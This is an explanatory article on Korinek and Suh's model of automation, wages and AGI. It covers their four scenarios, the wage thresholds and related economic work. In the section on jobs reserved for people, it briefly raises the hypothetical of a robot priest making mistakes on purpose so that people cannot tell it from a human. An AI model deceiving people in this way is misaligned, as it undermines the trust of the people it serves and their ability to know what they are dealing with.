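# Korinek and Suh's Business-as-Usual Scenario for Automation and Wages

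## The model and its four scenarios

The business-as-usual scenario is one of four paths for automation that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) set out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. On this path, machines take over about one percent of the remaining human work each year but never take over all of it, and wages keep rising. Two of the other paths lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek and Suh define as AI able to perform every task that humans can, and on those paths wages collapse. The same equations produce both results, depending on whether the difficulty of human work is assumed to have a limit and how fast machines are assumed to master harder tasks.

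Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia. Sablik (2025) reports in the interview *Anton Korinek* that he began by researching financial crises, turned entirely to AI over the past decade, and sits on the economic advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic. When he gave the keynote *Transformative AI* (2026) at the Bank of England in June 2026, he listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations. Suh was finishing a doctorate at Virginia when the paper appeared. His job market paper, listed on the university's page about him, is a study of how machines affect top labor incomes.

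Economists had modeled automation task by task since the 1990s, mostly to explain what happens when machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh use the same tools to ask what happens to output and wages when machines can do nearly all tasks, or all of them.

### Two views of the brain

The scenarios first reached policymakers through the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Finance & Development*. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), published in the December 2023 issue, drew on an early version of the paper and traced the disagreement about AI's economic future to a disagreement about the human brain.

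One view is that people can learn to do ever more complex tasks, effectively without limit. Economic history since the Industrial Revolution fits this view, since people moved into harder work as machines took over simple work, and one can extrapolate from that pattern. The other view is that the brain is a computing device that turns sights and sounds into actions and thoughts, with even creativity and intuition coming from neural circuits. On this view, the brain has a limit, so the tasks humans can do have a maximum complexity, which machines could one day exceed.

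Two centuries of workers moving up the scale do not show whether a ceiling exists, because workers would have moved up in the same way if there were a ceiling that machines had not yet come near. The brain's finite capacity is a reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not establish how high the ceiling is.

Korinek built three scenarios on this contrast. Under business as usual, AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, and displaced workers move into jobs that are on average more productive than the ones they lost. The other two scenarios assume a ceiling, with AGI arriving in 20 years or in five. Those dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain, so his probability for business as usual could be anywhere from just over 10 percent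 to almost 80 percent.

According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek presented the same three scenarios to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in April 2025, with AGI now 10 to 20 years away in one and two to five years away in another. He said the fastest was probably closest to what the leading AI laboratories predicted. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) published a newer set, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which runs only to 2030 and includes no probabilities.

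### Tasks, complexity and the automation index

Korinek and Suh break all work down into atomistic tasks, small units close to the basic functions of the brain. They use their own profession as an example. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists teaching the theories of economics as a single task. Korinek and Suh divide it into planning the lesson, recalling the theories, arranging them, preparing slides, producing speech, decoding students' questions and grading problem sets, all while keeping track of the plan. The teacher must also read students' expressions to judge how much they have understood. Machines do some of these tasks easily and others with difficulty.

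The stock of atomistic tasks never changes in this model. Other economists stress that new technology creates new kinds of work, which can make up for the work it destroys. Korinek and Suh answer that a new job only recombines old functions. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides on a desired output, drafts a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again, and people did all of that long before chatbots. A new occupation therefore adds nothing to the work that only humans can do, and wages depend on how much of that hard work is left. In the 2026 paper, by contrast, Korinek and colleagues let a number of new labor tasks appear for each task that AI automates.

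Each atomistic task has a complexity, which is how hard it is for a machine. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry out the task. Human effort is a poor guide to complexity. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation, while the brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking on two legs over rough ground feels effortless but requires a great deal of computation.

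The automation index, I, is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given date. It grows exponentially at a fixed rate g, which nothing else in the model affects. Korinek and Suh cite as precedents Moore's Law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, and the computation used to train leading AI systems, which had doubled roughly every six months. Because a single number describes what machines can do, a machine that can handle one task can handle every simpler one. The model therefore can't represent software advancing faster than robotics, for instance, although Korinek and Suh suggest that one could treat groups such as routine cognitive workers separately.

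The model orders all tasks from the simplest to the most complex, and the index rises through them over time. The automated share, Φ, is the share of tasks below the index. If the distribution is unbounded, tasks grow rarer as complexity rises, but some always remain above the index. Korinek and Suh model this case with a Pareto distribution, under which each doubling of the index automates the same proportion of the remaining tasks. If the distribution is bounded, there is a most complex task, and the index passes it on a definite date.

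Taken literally, an unbounded distribution means that people can perform tasks of any complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the brain's finite capacity. The paper offers a second reading that avoids this problem, in which society may refuse to give machines certain tasks, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, even when machines could do them.

### Production and the two regions

The economy combines all these tasks into one final output, Y. If y(i) is the amount of task i that it performs, then

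Y = A × [average over all tasks of y(i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is general productivity, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well a plentiful task can stand in for a scarce one. Korinek and Suh set σ below 1, which makes tasks gross complements, meaning that they substitute poorly for one another and the scarcest ones limit total output. Their simulations use σ = 0.5, which makes the formula A times the harmonic mean of the task amounts. If the economy performs half of its tasks at level 1 and half at level 9, the ordinary average is 5, but the harmonic mean is 1.8, and it can't exceed 2 however much the plentiful half expands. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek gave the extreme case of a product that takes 100 steps, of which machines can do only 99, so the last step limits how much anyone can make.

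Humans can do every task. Capital, which here covers machines of all kinds, can do only those below the index:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i is below I

y(i) = ℓ(i) if i is at or above I

where k(i) and ℓ(i) are the capital and labor that firms assign to the task. In an automated task one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labor. This is a convenient choice of units, and it later fixes how far wages can fall.

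Suppose first that people do only what machines cannot. Firms spread the capital stock K evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ. They spread the labor force L over the rest, and each of those gets L/(1−Φ). In a competitive market each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, and the formula then gives

wage ÷ return on capital = [(K/Φ) ÷ (L/(1−Φ))]^(1/σ)

A worker therefore earns more than a unit of capital as long as there are fewer workers per human task than units of capital per automated task, or equivalently, K/L > Φ/(1−Φ). This is region 1, where labor is scarce, and Korinek and Suh identify it with the past 200 years.

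Automation makes the condition K/L > Φ/(1−Φ) harder to meet because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates workers in fewer. Once the condition fails, the economy is in region 2. If automation goes any further, workers who stayed on human-only tasks would be worth less than machines, so firms move some of them back into automated tasks until every task receives the same input. Labor and capital are then interchangeable at the margin. Both earn A, so the wage has fallen to the return on capital even though some tasks still require a human. Output is A × (K + L).

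The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor and an automated share of about 61 percent. If capital stays at that level while automation advances, the ratio above takes these values:

| Automated share (Φ) | Capital per automated task (K/Φ) | Labor per human-only task (L/(1−Φ)) | Wage as a multiple of the return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.20 | 2.00 | 21.2 |
| 61% (start) | 7.57 | 2.55 | 8.8 |
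| 70% | 6.57 | 3.33 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.75 | 5.00 | 1.3 |
| 82% | 5.60 | 5.60 | 1.0 |

Labor stops being scarce once 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent, of tasks can be automated. Machines still cannot do almost a fifth of tasks, but those tasks no longer earn workers a premium because there are enough workers to cover them as fully as machines cover the rest. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity σ, though stronger complementarity makes the fall leading up to it steeper.

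More capital raises the threshold. With 9 units of capital per worker, labor stays scarce until machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and with 99 units, until they can do 99 percent. But the capital per worker needed to keep labor scarce grows without limit as Φ approaches 1, and at full automation no amount is enough. A bounded distribution therefore leads to region 2 however much people save. With an unbounded distribution, the outcome depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

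### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh run four versions of this economy, which differ only in how the tasks are distributed:

- Under business as usual the distribution is unbounded, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by one percent a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario the distribution is bounded, and machines reach the last task after 20 years.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario they reach it after five.
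- In the bout of automation AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, for example in cognitive jobs, but an endless tail of harder tasks remains.

The word "baseline" belongs to the 20-year path. Business as usual stands for the traditional view, in which automation carries on much as before.

In the two AGI scenarios, machines take over the same share of all tasks each year until none are left, about 2 percentage points a year on the 20-year path and about 8 on the five-year path. Under business as usual, they take over a constant proportion of the remaining tasks, which comes to 0.4 of a percentage point in the first year and less in every year after that. At this pace, about 2 percent of tasks would still need a human after three centuries. The remainder never reaches zero, so AGI does not arrive at any finite date. The tail in the bout of automation also prevents full AGI,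 but the early surge in that scenario is fast enough to push the economy into region 2 for a time.

An endless supply of tasks for humans does not by itself protect wages. According to one version of the paper's abstract, rising wages depend on a sufficiently thick tail of complex tasks. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they depend on automation that "proceeds sufficiently slowly". Both conditions concern the rate of automation, λg, where λ measures how quickly the tail thins out and g measures how quickly the index grows. Even if λg is one percent a year, the automated share passes 82 percent after about 79 years. Workers keep their premium after that only if the economy has by then built far more than 4.6 units of capital per worker.

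## Why wages keep rising under business as usual

Under business as usual, the economy builds the extra capital because automation makes investment more profitable and moves slowly enough for investment to keep up. The pace of automation depends on how the hardest tasks are distributed.

### The Pareto tail

Korinek and Suh assume that the share of tasks more complex than i is i^(−λ). The decay parameter λ describes how quickly tasks grow rarer as complexity rises, so a small λ means a thick tail with many very hard tasks in it. If the automation index grows at rate g, the share of tasks that only humans can do after t years is

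1 − Φ = (1 − Φ₀) × e^(−λgt)

where Φ₀ is the automated share at the start. In the simulation this human share starts at 39.2 percent, and at one percent a year it takes 69 years to halve and another 69 to halve again.

If the index follows Moore's Law and doubles every two years, g is about 0.35. λ must be about 0.029 for λg to equal one percent, which means that each doubling of the index automates 2 percent of the remaining tasks. To halve the human share, machines would have to handle tasks about 27 billion times as complex as the hardest ones they can handle at the start.

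Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach the same requirement in *Explosive growth from AI automation* when they consider what could keep AI from causing explosive growth. They argue that automation can be slow and steady only if some tasks are easy to automate and others take many orders of magnitude more resources. The business-as-usual scenario depends on this assumption, which is a strong one because the brain that does these tasks has finite capacity.

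### What automation does to the wage

When machines take over a task, output rises because firms can replace scarce labor with plentiful capital (the productivity effect). The workers who did the task move to the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less, and this lowers the wage (the displacement effect). According to the literature review *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose models of automation Korinek and Suh build on, found that the net effect on the demand for labor depends on which effect is stronger.

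Korinek and Suh add capital accumulation. Automation raises the return on capital, so households invest more, and the additional machines make labor scarce again. With their elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a constant labor force, the wage formula for region 1, where labor is still scarce, reduces to

wage growth = 2 × (output growth − λg)

The productivity effect and the new capital both raise output growth. Displacement lowers wage growth by λg, the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, so wages rise as long as output grows faster than λg.

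Without new capital, output does not grow fast enough to keep wages rising. If capital stays at 4.6 units per worker, wages peak, by the formula, when about 58 percent of tasks are automated. The simulation starts past that peak, at 60.8 percent. At the start, automating one percent of the remaining human tasks raises output by only 0.87 percent, so wages fall by about a quarter of a percent. The decline then steepens. After 79 years at the business-as-usual pace, when labor would stop being scarce, the wage would be 64 percent lower than at the start.

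At first, capital growth of only about 0.4 percent a year is enough to keep the wage from falling. Under business as usual, capital grows by 2 percent a year in the long run. At that rate, the economy has about 22 units of capital per worker after 79 years, and a worker earns about 23 times as much as a unit of capital, up from 8.8 times at the start.

Korinek and colleagues rely on the same mechanism in their 2026 scenarios. In the long run, when the economy can add machines without lowering the return on them, all the productivity gains go to wages. Over a few years, capital only partly adjusts, and its owners keep some of the gains. Slow automation therefore helps workers partly because it gives capital time to adjust.

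### How fast is too fast

Proposition 7 of the paper compares the rate of automation with the fastest rate at which households will let capital grow, (A − ρ − δ)/η. Here A = 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year once machines do nearly everything, ρ = 0.04 is the rate at which households discount the future, δ = 0.1 is depreciation, and η = 2 measures how reluctant households are to let their consumption vary over time. Korinek and Suh's values give a maximum capital growth rate of 18 percent a year.

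If automation is slow, capital easily grows fast enough to handle the automated tasks, and only the tasks people still do limit output. A 1 percent fall in the share of tasks done by people then raises output by 2 percent, because each remaining task gets 1 percent more labor and the tasks that limit output make up 1 percent less of the total. That share falls at rate λg, so output and wages both grow at 2λg.

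This continues until the automation rate, λg, reaches 9 percent and 2λg reaches 18 percent. Beyond that, capital cannot grow fast enough to match 2λg. Output still grows by 18 percent a year, but wages grow by only 2 × (18% − λg). When the automation rate exceeds 18 percent, automation proceeds faster than capital grows, and the economy enters region 2, where a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

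| Rate of automation (λg) | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| above 18% | 18% | none: the wage falls to A and stays there |

Every row of this table assumes an endless supply of tasks for humans, yet wages still collapse in the last row. Korinek and Suh give two conditions in different versions of their abstract, a thick tail and slow automation. Slow automation is closer to the proposition, because the thresholds apply to the product of λ and g. Wages collapse if the index moves through the tail fast enough, however thick the tail is.

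Business as usual is well within the range where wages keep rising. In the simulation, output grows by about 2 percent a year, close to how fast advanced countries have grown over the past century. The labor share falls slightly from its initial 66 percent, so wages at first grow a little more slowly than output.

The proposition wrongly has the labor share rising to one when λg is between 9 and 18 percent. If λg is 12 percent, for example, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent, so labor's share of income must shrink toward zero. The proof in the paper's appendix also gives zero for this range. The printed value of one matches a different case, which the proof rules out.

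The distance from the thresholds depends on the tail. If the index doubled every six months, as training computation has, λg would be 4 percent with the same λ of 0.029, and wages would grow by 8 percent a year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that effective training computation grows tenfold a year when better algorithms are included. λg would then be 6.6 percent, still in the range where faster automation means faster wage growth. For λg to reach 18 percent, the index would have to double about every six weeks.

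These results depend on the value of λ, which nobody has measured. The figure of 0.029 assumes that one percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year when the index grows at the pace of Moore's Law. If λ were 0.13, an index that doubled every six months would be enough to reach the 18 percent threshold.

Faster wage growth also requires more saving. In the proof, long-run capital growth can't exceed A times the savings rate, minus the depreciation rate, so 2 percent growth requires households to save at least 24 percent of output, and 8 percent growth requires at least 36 percent. The proposition assumes a savings rate of 56 percent, which is what households would choose as automation nears completion. Business as usual requires much less. Replacing worn-out capital already takes about 22 percent of output at the start of the simulation, so the savings rate only has to be slightly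 higher than that.

### The historical record

The best-known argument for a lasting tail is that two centuries of automation have not eliminated the need for human work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed how this could be consistent with the steady growth and stable income shares of the twentieth century. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the pattern a Pareto tail produces. Growth is steady, and labor still receives about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks it performs approaches zero.

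This result comes from the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When a sector such as farming improves quickly, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while spending shifts toward whatever is essential and hard to improve. But Aghion and his co-authors chose the constant fraction because it produces steady growth. They wrote that economists did not know enough to say what determines the pace of automation.

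Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure that pace. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that have been essential to each sector for decades, then estimate how automated each one was at different dates. For American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, with only a slight slowdown since 2000.

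Korinek and Suh's formula implies that an automation rate of 1.7 percent would raise wages by 3.4 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks substitute for one another even less well, with an elasticity of 0.3 . With that elasticity, the same automation rate accounts for about 2.4 percentage points of annual growth in the effective productivity of labor, close to the actual figure of 2.3. This supports Korinek and Suh's choice to let automation and capital drive all the growth in their simulation.

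Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, though. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, other sources could account for as much as 1.1 of the 2.3 points. Their tasks are also far larger than Korinek and Suh's atomistic ones.

Even an accurate measurement would not show whether the tail is endless. Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which AI continues the historical pattern, under three alternative assumptions: 3 percent of tasks stay with humans forever, machines take over every task by a finite date, or the human share approaches zero without reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

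### Bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in their model weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. In their extreme case, machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. Output rises by only 18 percent, or by 50 percent with Korinek and Suh's elasticity, because the other two-thirds of the economy still limits production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

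This argument explains why the last human tasks would pay well, but it does not show that there will always be such tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to stay with people, such as calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building. They expect this to last for at least several decades, whereas in the model some tasks stay human forever. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's own model where a few percent of tasks stay human permanently, the capital share eventually falls to zero and workers receive all income.

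In Korinek and Suh's model, machines never get better at tasks they already perform, so the economy can get more done in automated tasks only by building more machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If this continues, wages could keep rising with less saving than Korinek and Suh's thresholds require, because a better machine does the work of several old ones.

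### New tasks

The tail could also last because people keep adding new tasks to it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, as Aghion and colleagues describe it, researchers can either automate existing tasks or discover new ones. If they create tasks as quickly as they automate them, the automated share of tasks and labor's share of income both stay constant.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. This assumes that a machine able to do every part of a job can also combine the parts. If coordinating the parts of a long job is itself a hard task, new and more complicated jobs could add to the work that only humans can do, and the stock of tasks would not be fixed.

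Jones and Tonetti doubt the value of new tasks for another reason. When tasks are complements, each new one is another possible bottleneck, so adding tasks can lower output. They therefore treat most innovation as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

### Jobs reserved for people

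Society could also preserve a tail of unautomated tasks by reserving certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and model the choice with a second distribution, which gives the index level at which society agrees to automate each task. If enough tasks stay reserved, labor remains scarce and wages keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible.

Korinek and Suh also explain why such reservations might not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving cases to people could become hard to defend. A robot priest might become so hard to tell from a human that the preference for a human no longer mattered. They suggest that it could even make mistakes on purpose to avoid detection.

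A government could go further and limit automation across the whole economy. Korinek and Suh calculate that, with their parameters, wages would grow fastest in the long run if automation proceeded at a constant 9 percent a year. That is far above the business-as-usual rate, because workers gain from automation as long as capital grows fast enough to keep up with it. In the AGI scenario in which machines master every task within 20 years, a government following this policy would start slowing automation in year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

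Limiting automation reduces output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. The limit lowers the return on capital, so people invest less, and the loss compounds. Workers would still be much better off than after a wage collapse. But society would give up more output every year to keep their labor scarce, and the pressure to lift the limit would probably grow too.

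## How wages collapse in the AGI scenarios and beyond them

Unless society limits automation, wages keep rising only if there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. The main reason to doubt that such tasks will remain is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation.

### A ceiling on human tasks

A finite brain implies a most complex human task, and an automation index that grows exponentially must eventually pass it.

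Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith (2020) on the brain's computing capacity. For this report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at less than 10 percent.

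The business-as-usual scenario is hard to reconcile with a finite brain. In this scenario, an index that follows Moore's Law has to grow by a factor of about 27 billion to halve the human share of tasks. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. If machines can already do anything a brain does in one second, half of today's human-only tasks would each take more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime, although atomistic tasks are supposed to be small.

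One way out is to count the computation needed to create the software as well as to run it. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than using it. One of his examples, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 operations per image but took 10^19 to train. Including training makes the ceiling much higher, which delays full automation but doesn't rule it out.

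Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that new kinds of work do not remove the ceiling either, because machines with all human capabilities could also do any new task people invented. They add that today's lists of tasks may still make full automation look closer than it is, because new and often more complex work keeps appearing.

### The 20-year and five-year paths

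Korinek and Suh took their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it would arrive between 2028 and 2043. Hinton still expected AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime when Fortune (2026) reported on a conversation with him in June 2026. The dates are one researcher's forecast, and the model does not confirm them.

On the 20-year path, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. On the five-year path, they collapse after about three years. Investment has little time to delay the collapse in the faster case, since labor would stay scarce for 2.7 years even with no new capital. After the collapse, output growth settles at its maximum of 18 percent a year.

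Rising wages therefore do not mean that workers are safe. In one example from Korinek and Suh, there are ten units of capital per worker and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before the automated share reaches 91 percent.

### Why saving cannot prevent the collapse

Korinek and Suh prove that wages always lie between two limits. The lower limit is the wage if households never add any capital. The upper limit is the wage if capital adjusts instantly, growing until its return falls to 14 percent a year, just enough to cover depreciation and households' impatience. Their formulas give these values for the 20-year path:

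| Year | Automated share | Capital per worker needed to keep labor scarce | Upper limit on the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.6 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 80% | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| 15 | 90% | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| 18 | 96% | 24.5 | 79 |
| 19 | 98% | 50 | 301 |
| 20 | 100% | no amount is enough | 0.50 |

Households that saved more from the start could postpone the collapse, and wages could rise enormously in the meantime. But capital raises wages only because workers do tasks that machines can't. Once machines can do every task, adding another machine increases output without making any worker more valuable, and the upper limit on wages immediately drops to 0.50. This holds for a wide range of household preferences.

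### How far wages fall

Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.40, so a fall to 0.50 is a loss of about 64 percent. The model's single household owns all the capital, and its total income rises sharply even as its wage falls, but the loss matters for people who live on their wages.

The floor of 0.50 comes from the assumption that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive at automated tasks. A unit of capital costs one unit of output, or about eight and a half months of the starting wage. So in the model, a machine at that price can eventually do everything a worker does.

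Suppose instead that replacing a worker in automated tasks took three such units. As long as labor was very scarce, nothing would change, because nobody would be doing those tasks by hand. But the wage floor would be 1.50, slightly above the starting wage.

Trammell and Korinek criticize the earlier paper, which Korinek also co-wrote, arguing that today's data are consistent with many different wages after full automation. The data show how capital and labor work together when machines can do only some tasks, but not how much capital it would take to replace a worker completely. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages a robust result, but think the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds.

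### Collapse with an endless tail

Wages can also collapse when some tasks always remain for people. In the bout-of-automation scenario, the early surge in automation outpaces investment, and wages fall to the floor much as they do on the five-year path. Automation then slows while capital keeps growing. Around year 9 there is enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages start to rise.

This simulation lets existing capital move freely into newly automated tasks. In another version, Korinek and Suh assume that these tasks need computing hardware that nobody has built yet. At first people keep doing them, and wages fall gradually as the hardware accumulates. Once the last workers have left those tasks, further investment in hardware raises wages again. The hardware earns very high returns until there is enough of it.

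Wages face a longer-lasting threat from inputs that people cannot produce more of, such as minerals or land. Korinek and Suh extend the business-as-usual case with a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of income. Each new machine then has fewer minerals to work with, so the return on capital falls until households stop adding capital. Automation continues, and eventually there is too little capital to keep labor scarce. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. In the long run, wages settle at 0.14 because workers earn only the return on capital.

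The dates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If automation proceeds at one percent a year, machines could do 69 percent of tasks after 25 years, and labor would stay scarce as long as there were more than 2.3 units of capital per worker. The main simulation starts with twice that much. Either capital falls by half in this version, or automation is faster than one percent a year. The point at which households stop investing also depends on the assumed size of the mineral stock.

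Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit will bind soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, a share that has not risen appreciably, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. But they accept that a fixed factor makes the outlook for wages worse.

Average wages can also hide some workers' losses. In the basic model every worker can do every task, but Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. When the index passes a worker's limit, that worker's wage falls to the floor. If there is no highest skill level, a shrinking minority earns ever more, while the share of workers at the floor approaches 100 percent. Most people would then fare very badly under business as usual, even though some human work would always remain.

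Who loses would depend on which tasks are hard for machines, so the losers would not necessarily be today's lowest earners. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which AI narrowed productivity gaps between people in coding, customer service and writing, and others in which it widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

High wages could speed up automation, but Korinek and Suh's index grows at a fixed rate however expensive labor becomes. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, even if the machine never improves. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* concludes that labor's share of income could fall even if tasks have no maximum complexity. There would still be tasks that no machine could do at any price, but firms would have a growing incentive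 to make machines that could do them.

### Automated research

Wages may also recover after labor has lost its scarcity. A worker then earns A, the economy's general productivity, which Korinek and Suh hold constant in their main simulations. They also study a version in which research raises A and machines gradually take over research tasks. More capital then produces more discoveries, which raise output, and some of that output is invested in more capital.

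If Γ is the automated share of research tasks, growth accelerates without limit once

Γ ÷ [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

where θ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors which implies that 1 − θ is about 3, meaning that ideas get much harder to find. If machines could do half of all research tasks, the takeoff would then begin when they could do 83 percent of production tasks. If they could do all research, 67 percent would be enough, not far above the 61 percent at which the main simulation starts.

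Korinek and Suh prove that, past that point, output and wages reach infinity in a finite time. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including a fixed savings rate, no depreciation and tasks that substitute for one another more easily than in the main simulations. They expect scarce fixed factors to halt this growth eventually, but they do not model research and fixed factors together, so their paper does not show whether wages would rise far before those factors pulled them down.

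### Wages tied to the cost of computation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do any work with a finite amount of computation. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, from supplementary work ("accessory" in an earlier draft), such as hospitality or crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes infinitely valuable, but it can grow without more supplementary work.

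As computing power becomes abundant, computers take over all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them, and may keep some supplementary work because the computers are worth more elsewhere. A worker can earn no more than the cost of the computation needed to replace them. If replacing a nurse took 100 units of computing capacity and each unit could earn $500 a year in other uses, a nurse could earn at most $50,000 a year. Total output grows with computing power while wages remain capped, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

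Korinek and Suh's wage floor works in the same way, except that one unit of capital replaces any worker. In Restrepo's model, the amount of capital needed varies by skill, so people whose work takes a lot of computation to replicate can earn high wages after AGI.

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no computing power, which is his baseline for the time before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much outside it. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this result because its wage is 0.50 both without any automation and after full automation, even though workers lose 64 percent compared with today.

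The zone would not restore today's wages, because doing so would require the machines workers use today. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with 4.6 units of capital produces about 2.14 units of output a year. After AGI, the same capital could earn 2.30 elsewhere without any worker, so the zone's output would not cover the rent on its machines and would leave nothing for wages.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) likewise question whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that rare materials could limit growth regardless of AGI. In their podcast episode on the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a related objection that AI might use up the resources people in the zone would need. Benzell nevertheless gave a 70 percent chance that average real wages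 will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71 percent after discussing the paper.

In Restrepo's model, how abruptly wages change depends on what holds automation back. If software is ready but computers are scarce, total wages rise smoothly, although some groups are worse off for a time. If computers are plentiful but software isn't ready, a group's wages drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only that group could do. The number of computers could matter a lot at first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, all the Nvidia AI chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would reach a billion researchers in five and a half years.

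In Restrepo's model, wages stop growing once they reach the cost of replacing workers with computers, unless computers also do science and their discoveries make everyone more productive. With Bloom's estimate, wages would then grow by 10 percent a year if computing power grew by 30 percent a year. Output never becomes infinite because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that rising output is invested in ever more capital.

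### When machines are imperfect substitutes

Trammell and Korinek show that wages depend heavily on whether workers and machines become perfect substitutes, as they do in region 2 of Korinek and Suh's model. If machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for workers, wages can rise rapidly as capital accumulates. They compare robots to immigrants with different skills, who raise the total wages of existing workers, though workers in some occupations lose out.

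A fixed factor weakens this effect. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and only machines improve, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20. If resources earn 10 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's example, the elasticity has to be below 10.

Wages can also rise under perfect substitution if technology keeps making workers themselves more productive. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) contains a similar result, in which labor income can survive near full automation if workers' productivity or the capital stock grows fast enough to offset the loss of human tasks.

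But better robots can also draw capital away from the equipment that people use. Trammell and Korinek model an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector, which leaves workers with less equipment. If a third of the human sector's income goes to the owners of equipment, wages fall unless workers' productivity grows at least half as fast as robots improve. This can happen even if workers keep all their tasks.

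## Evidence on which scenario the economy is following

Which path the economy is on depends on whether the tasks only humans can do ever run out, how fast machines are taking them over, and whether capital is growing fast enough to keep labor scarce. Nobody can observe these things directly. In his 2023 article, Korinek suggested that policymakers watch four kinds of indicators instead. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are the most direct measure of how well AI performs work tasks. Investment in research, talent and computer chips shows how much of society's resources is going into AI. Adoption figures show whether businesses use the systems, and productivity and labor-market statistics eventually show the effect on the whole economy.

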